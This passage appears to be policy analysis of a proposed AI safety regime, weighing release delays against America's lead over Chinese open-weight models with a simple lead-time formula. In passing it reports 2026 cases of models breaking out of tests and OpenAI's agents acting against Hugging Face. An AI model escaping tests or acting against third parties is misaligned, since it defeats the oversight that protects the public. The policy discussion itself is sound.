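A regime that bound only American developers would still do some good. Most of the known 2026 cases of models breaking out of tests involved American companies. Rules on running those tests, reporting incidents and admitting auditors would protect outsiders whatever Moonshot did, and would hardly slow anyone down. Strict security for model weights would even help members stay ahead, since a rival that steals a model saves the cost of training one.

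Rules that delay or withhold models work better the further members are ahead of other developers. According to China Daily's summary, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that the best open-weight models were in some cases less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and named several Chinese models among those narrowing the gap. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can use its dangerous abilities, however careful American companies have been with their own models.

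Suppose the regime's members are L months ahead of non-members but delay training by D months. When a member's model shows a dangerous new ability, such as finding flaws in hospital software, defenders have L − D months to prepare before a non-member publishes a model with the same ability. Defenders need T months, so the regime protects the public only if L is at least D + T.

If defenders need four months, a six-week delay like Anthropic's requires a lead of at least five and a half months. An eight-month lead would allow two such delays, but a third would leave defenders only three and a half months. With a four-month lead, even one delay would leave them short. The four months is a guess, and the right figure would differ for software flaws and for vaccines. A delay may also shorten the lead by less than its own length, because research continues during it and Chinese developers learn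 some of their methods from American models. Zuckerberg's warning that even a month could risk America's lead would be right if the lead were very short, but a month is an eighth of an eight-month lead.

American developers may lose customers before they lose their lead over China. When Hugging Face tried to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, the safeguards on closed American models blocked its requests, so it used an open Chinese model instead. If SAFA's rules delayed American models or made them less useful, companies that already use Qwen or Kimi could move more of their work to those models. Members would then press SAFA to relax the rules, citing competition from China, whether or not the lead had shrunk.

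OpenAI decides for itself when a rival's release justifies loosening its own requirements. A contract could instead specify the lead at which a delay rule lapses and have an outsider measure it. Measuring the lead would be easier than most of SAFA's work, because anybody can download an open Chinese model and test it. It would become much harder if Beijing restricted exports and Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models.
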